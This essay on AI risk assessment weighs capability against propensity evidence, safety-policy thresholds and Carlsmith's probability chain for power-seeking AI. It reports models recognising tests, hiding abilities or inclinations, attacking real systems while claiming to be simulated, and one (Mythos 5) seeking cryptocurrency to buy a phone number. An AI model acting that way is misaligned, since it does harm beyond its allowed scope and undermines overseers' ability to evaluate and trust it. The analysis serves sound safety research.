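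Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated PyPI incident, the two newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Such a test may overestimate the harm they would do in the real world. But Mythos 5 made the same statement while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even when the model says it is in a simulation.

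Greater capability also changes how often a model faces a situation where breaking the rules would help it. Suppose a model fails to find a legitimate solution to 40 per cent of its tasks and breaks the rules in 10 per cent of those cases, or 4 per cent of all tasks. A more capable model gets stuck on only 5 per cent of the same tasks and breaks the rules in 30 per cent of those cases, or 1.5 per cent of all tasks. It breaks the rules less often overall, although it is three times as likely to do so when stuck. If people then give it harder tasks, so that it gets stuck 40 per cent of the time, it will break the rules in 12 per cent of all tasks.

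### Why safety policies use capability thresholds

Many AI companies' safety policies set their main thresholds on capability alone. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached the High level needed safeguards before release, however well it behaved. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" work similarly. Using such a threshold to decide whether a model needs safeguards amounts to assuming the worst case, a propensity of 1.

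In cases of misuse, a criminal supplies the intent, so the model's own inclinations matter only to the extent that they make it refuse to help, and jailbreaking can defeat refusals. Propensity is also fragile evidence, because it changes with the wording of a tool's name and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Good results can also fail to carry over to a new situation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested four models for research sabotage and found no confirmed cases. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 happened three months later. The two results are compatible because they concern different behaviour, but it would have been wrong to take the April result as a general sign of good conduct. Anthropic admits that its own pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe.

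Sehwag and colleagues reply that capability tests can mislead as well. A model may hide what it can do, or gain an ability quickly when someone gives it a new tool. A developer who has measured only capability then doesn't know how the model would use the new ability. Capability thresholds also stop distinguishing between the leading models once all of them exceed the thresholds. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 can both attack a software library, but a company choosing which to release should care that one did severe harm in 80 per cent of simulated runs and the other in 30 per cent.

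A failed propensity test is also stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is reckless. A reckless model would misbehave in the test 60 per cent of the time, and a careful one 5 per cent. If the model misbehaves, the chance that it is reckless rises to 92 per cent. If it behaves well, the chance falls only to 30 per cent. If reckless models recognise most tests and so misbehave only 10 per cent of the time, a pass barely lowers the chance, to 49 per cent, but a failure still raises it to 67 per cent.

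This suggests that a developer can use evidence of propensity to add safeguards when a model behaves badly, but should be slow to remove them when it behaves well. For a very capable model, a good test result would need support from other evidence, such as a long record of monitored use in similar situations.

### How developers combine the two

Developers usually report capability and propensity separately, then combine them in an argument about risk. System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, typically have separate chapters on dangerous abilities and on behaviour.

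In its first sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not negligible. This judgment rested partly on propensity, since Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals. It also rested on capability, since Anthropic doubted that the model could reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic did not assign numbers to these claims and multiply them.

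Anthropic's 2026 assessment of the cybersecurity incidents gives three of the models colour ratings, from red to green, on matters such as how they treated evidence that their surroundings were real. It calls the ratings subjective and doesn't multiply them or otherwise combine them into a score. Multiplying them would have the same faults as multiplying any other ordinal ratings.

A safety argument that rests on both low capability and low propensity has to account for dependence between the two. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is capable of hidden sabotage and a 10 per cent chance that it is inclined to attempt it. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 1 per cent. But much of the evidence of good behaviour comes from tests, and a model that can hide sabotage can probably also hide its inclinations during a test. If there is a 50 per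 cent chance that a capable model is also inclined to sabotage, the chance of both is 5 per cent. The developer therefore needs to ask how good the evidence about behaviour would be if the model turned out to be capable after all.

### Carlsmith's chain

The best-known estimate of AI risk that does multiply probabilities is older than all these reports. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. He considered systems that have advanced abilities, can make plans, and understand how power works in the world. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

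| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
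| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Capability matters most in the first and fifth steps, and propensity in the third and fourth.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. Faster progress in AI could not have justified this increase by making only the first step more likely, because raising that step to 100 per cent brings the product to only 8 per cent. At least one later step also had to become more likely.

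Open Philanthropy had asked several people to review the original report, and their estimates of the risk varied enormously. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it above 77 per cent, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at about one in five million. Soares and others worried about the multiple stage fallacy, in which multiplying a long chain of probabilities gives an answer that is too low. But Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, so multiplying them is valid. The reviewers accepted the same arithmetic but disagreed about the probabilities, especially those that depend on how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power and whether people would correct the failures in time.

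Carlsmith's argument doesn't require malice either. Money, access and influence help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them just to finish its work. Anthropic reports that during the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. This is a small, real example of a model seeking resources to complete a task, but it involved far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and one incident can't show how likely AI systems are to cause that much.
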